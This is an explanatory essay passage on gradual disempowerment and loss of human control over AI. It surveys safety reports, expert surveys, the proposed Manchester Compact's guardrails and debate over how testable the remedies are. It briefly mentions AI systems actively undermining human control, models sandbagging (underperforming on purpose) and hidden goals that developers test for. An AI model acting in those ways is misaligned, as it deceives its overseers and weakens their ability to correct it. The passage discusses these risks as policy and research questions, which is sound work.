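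The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the subject much less space. Its section on loss of control covers only active loss, in which AI systems undermine human control. A footnote sets aside passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily, and refers readers to a section on human autonomy that discusses it in part. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the previous edition of the safety report had already described passive loss as the result of competition and strong trust in AI, with decisions growing too complex or opaque for people to oversee.

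*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a category for loss of human agency and autonomy. One expert chose it as a top concern, expecting the world to neglect it over the next five years even though that might be the only time when people can act to avoid the worst outcomes. Another kept their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 10% under business as usual and 5% with pragmatic measures, because low-cost controls seldom address gradual disempowerment or the locking-in of values. These two comments may not represent the whole group.

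The careers organisation 80,000 Hours labels its profile of gradual disempowerment "exploratory". It names four organisations where people might do relevant research: Kulveit's own group, Forethought, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker and the biggest funder of 80,000 Hours. It expects policy careers to matter later, once people better understand the threat and its possible solutions. Duvenaud's 2025 conference on life after AGI brought some of the researchers together, and by October 2026 CBS News had brought the subject to a general audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

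AI companies have written about parts of the problem. Daly notes that OpenAI's principles call for key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes, but also cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, so companies currently have a large head start in making those decisions. Anthropic staff worked with two of the 2025 paper's authors on the study of disempowering conversations. But OpenAI's safety frameworks, which can delay a release, set their thresholds by what a model can do, and a general commitment to democracy is much weaker than such a threshold.

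### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to secure during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and lists four guardrails:

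1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine and staying out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a letter to him from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

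The proposal therefore deals mainly with loss of control over AI systems. A government could replace nearly all its benefits officers with AI and still satisfy the first three guardrails, provided the AI follows ministers' instructions, its developer reports every fault, and outside experts approve it. But claimants would no longer meet an official who could use her judgement, and the government would need fewer citizens to run the country. The fourth guardrail is broad enough to cover almost anything, but its examples are about beneficial uses and misuse.

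The requirement that people be able to step in might cover some passive loss of control. Officials who no longer understood their own AI could not step in, even if it was working as its developer intended. The requirement would help here only if it applied to the ministries and companies that use AI as well as to its developers. Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which assumes that governments will continue to do so.

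The G20 has not agreed the compact's text, so negotiators could still add a provision on institutions, such as a duty to publish which public decisions AI makes. The compact might also give countries a forum for coordination, without which Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will fail. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to The Straits Times, Burnham accepted that countries would have to start acting before G20 leaders meet in November 2027.

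### Whether the proposals are too vague

A funder who pays for a test of sandbagging can expect a measurement of how often a model underperforms on purpose, but may not know what a finished project on "ecosystem alignment" would look like, or what result would show that it had failed. 80,000 Hours says it is unclear which interventions are best, and lists the possible lack of good solutions among the reasons to doubt that gradual disempowerment is a pressing problem.

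Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is that the field needs basic research before it can produce detailed plans, and that some of this research is specific enough to start now. For instance, they ask how to measure whether an intervention works. Research on takeover also began with abstract arguments about deceptive machines, and developers now test for hidden goals. The study of Claude conversations made similar progress on a small part of gradual disempowerment by turning a general worry about dependence into rates that other researchers can check.

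AI delegates would be fairly easy to test. A city could take 1,000 tenants in disputes with their landlords, give a random half a delegate, and compare the results after a year. It could then repeat the trial with landlords who had a stronger model. If the tenants' advantage disappeared, delegates alone would not protect people who can't afford the best AI. Researchers could run similar trials of oversight rules by checking whether the people who sign off on decisions can still explain them.

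The objection is much stronger against attempts to align whole systems. A trial in one city can show that delegates or oversight rules work there, but not that people would keep their influence once companies, governments and media all relied on AI. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene, but no experiment can show that a plan has failed until someone describes the society it is meant to produce in enough detail to recognise it.
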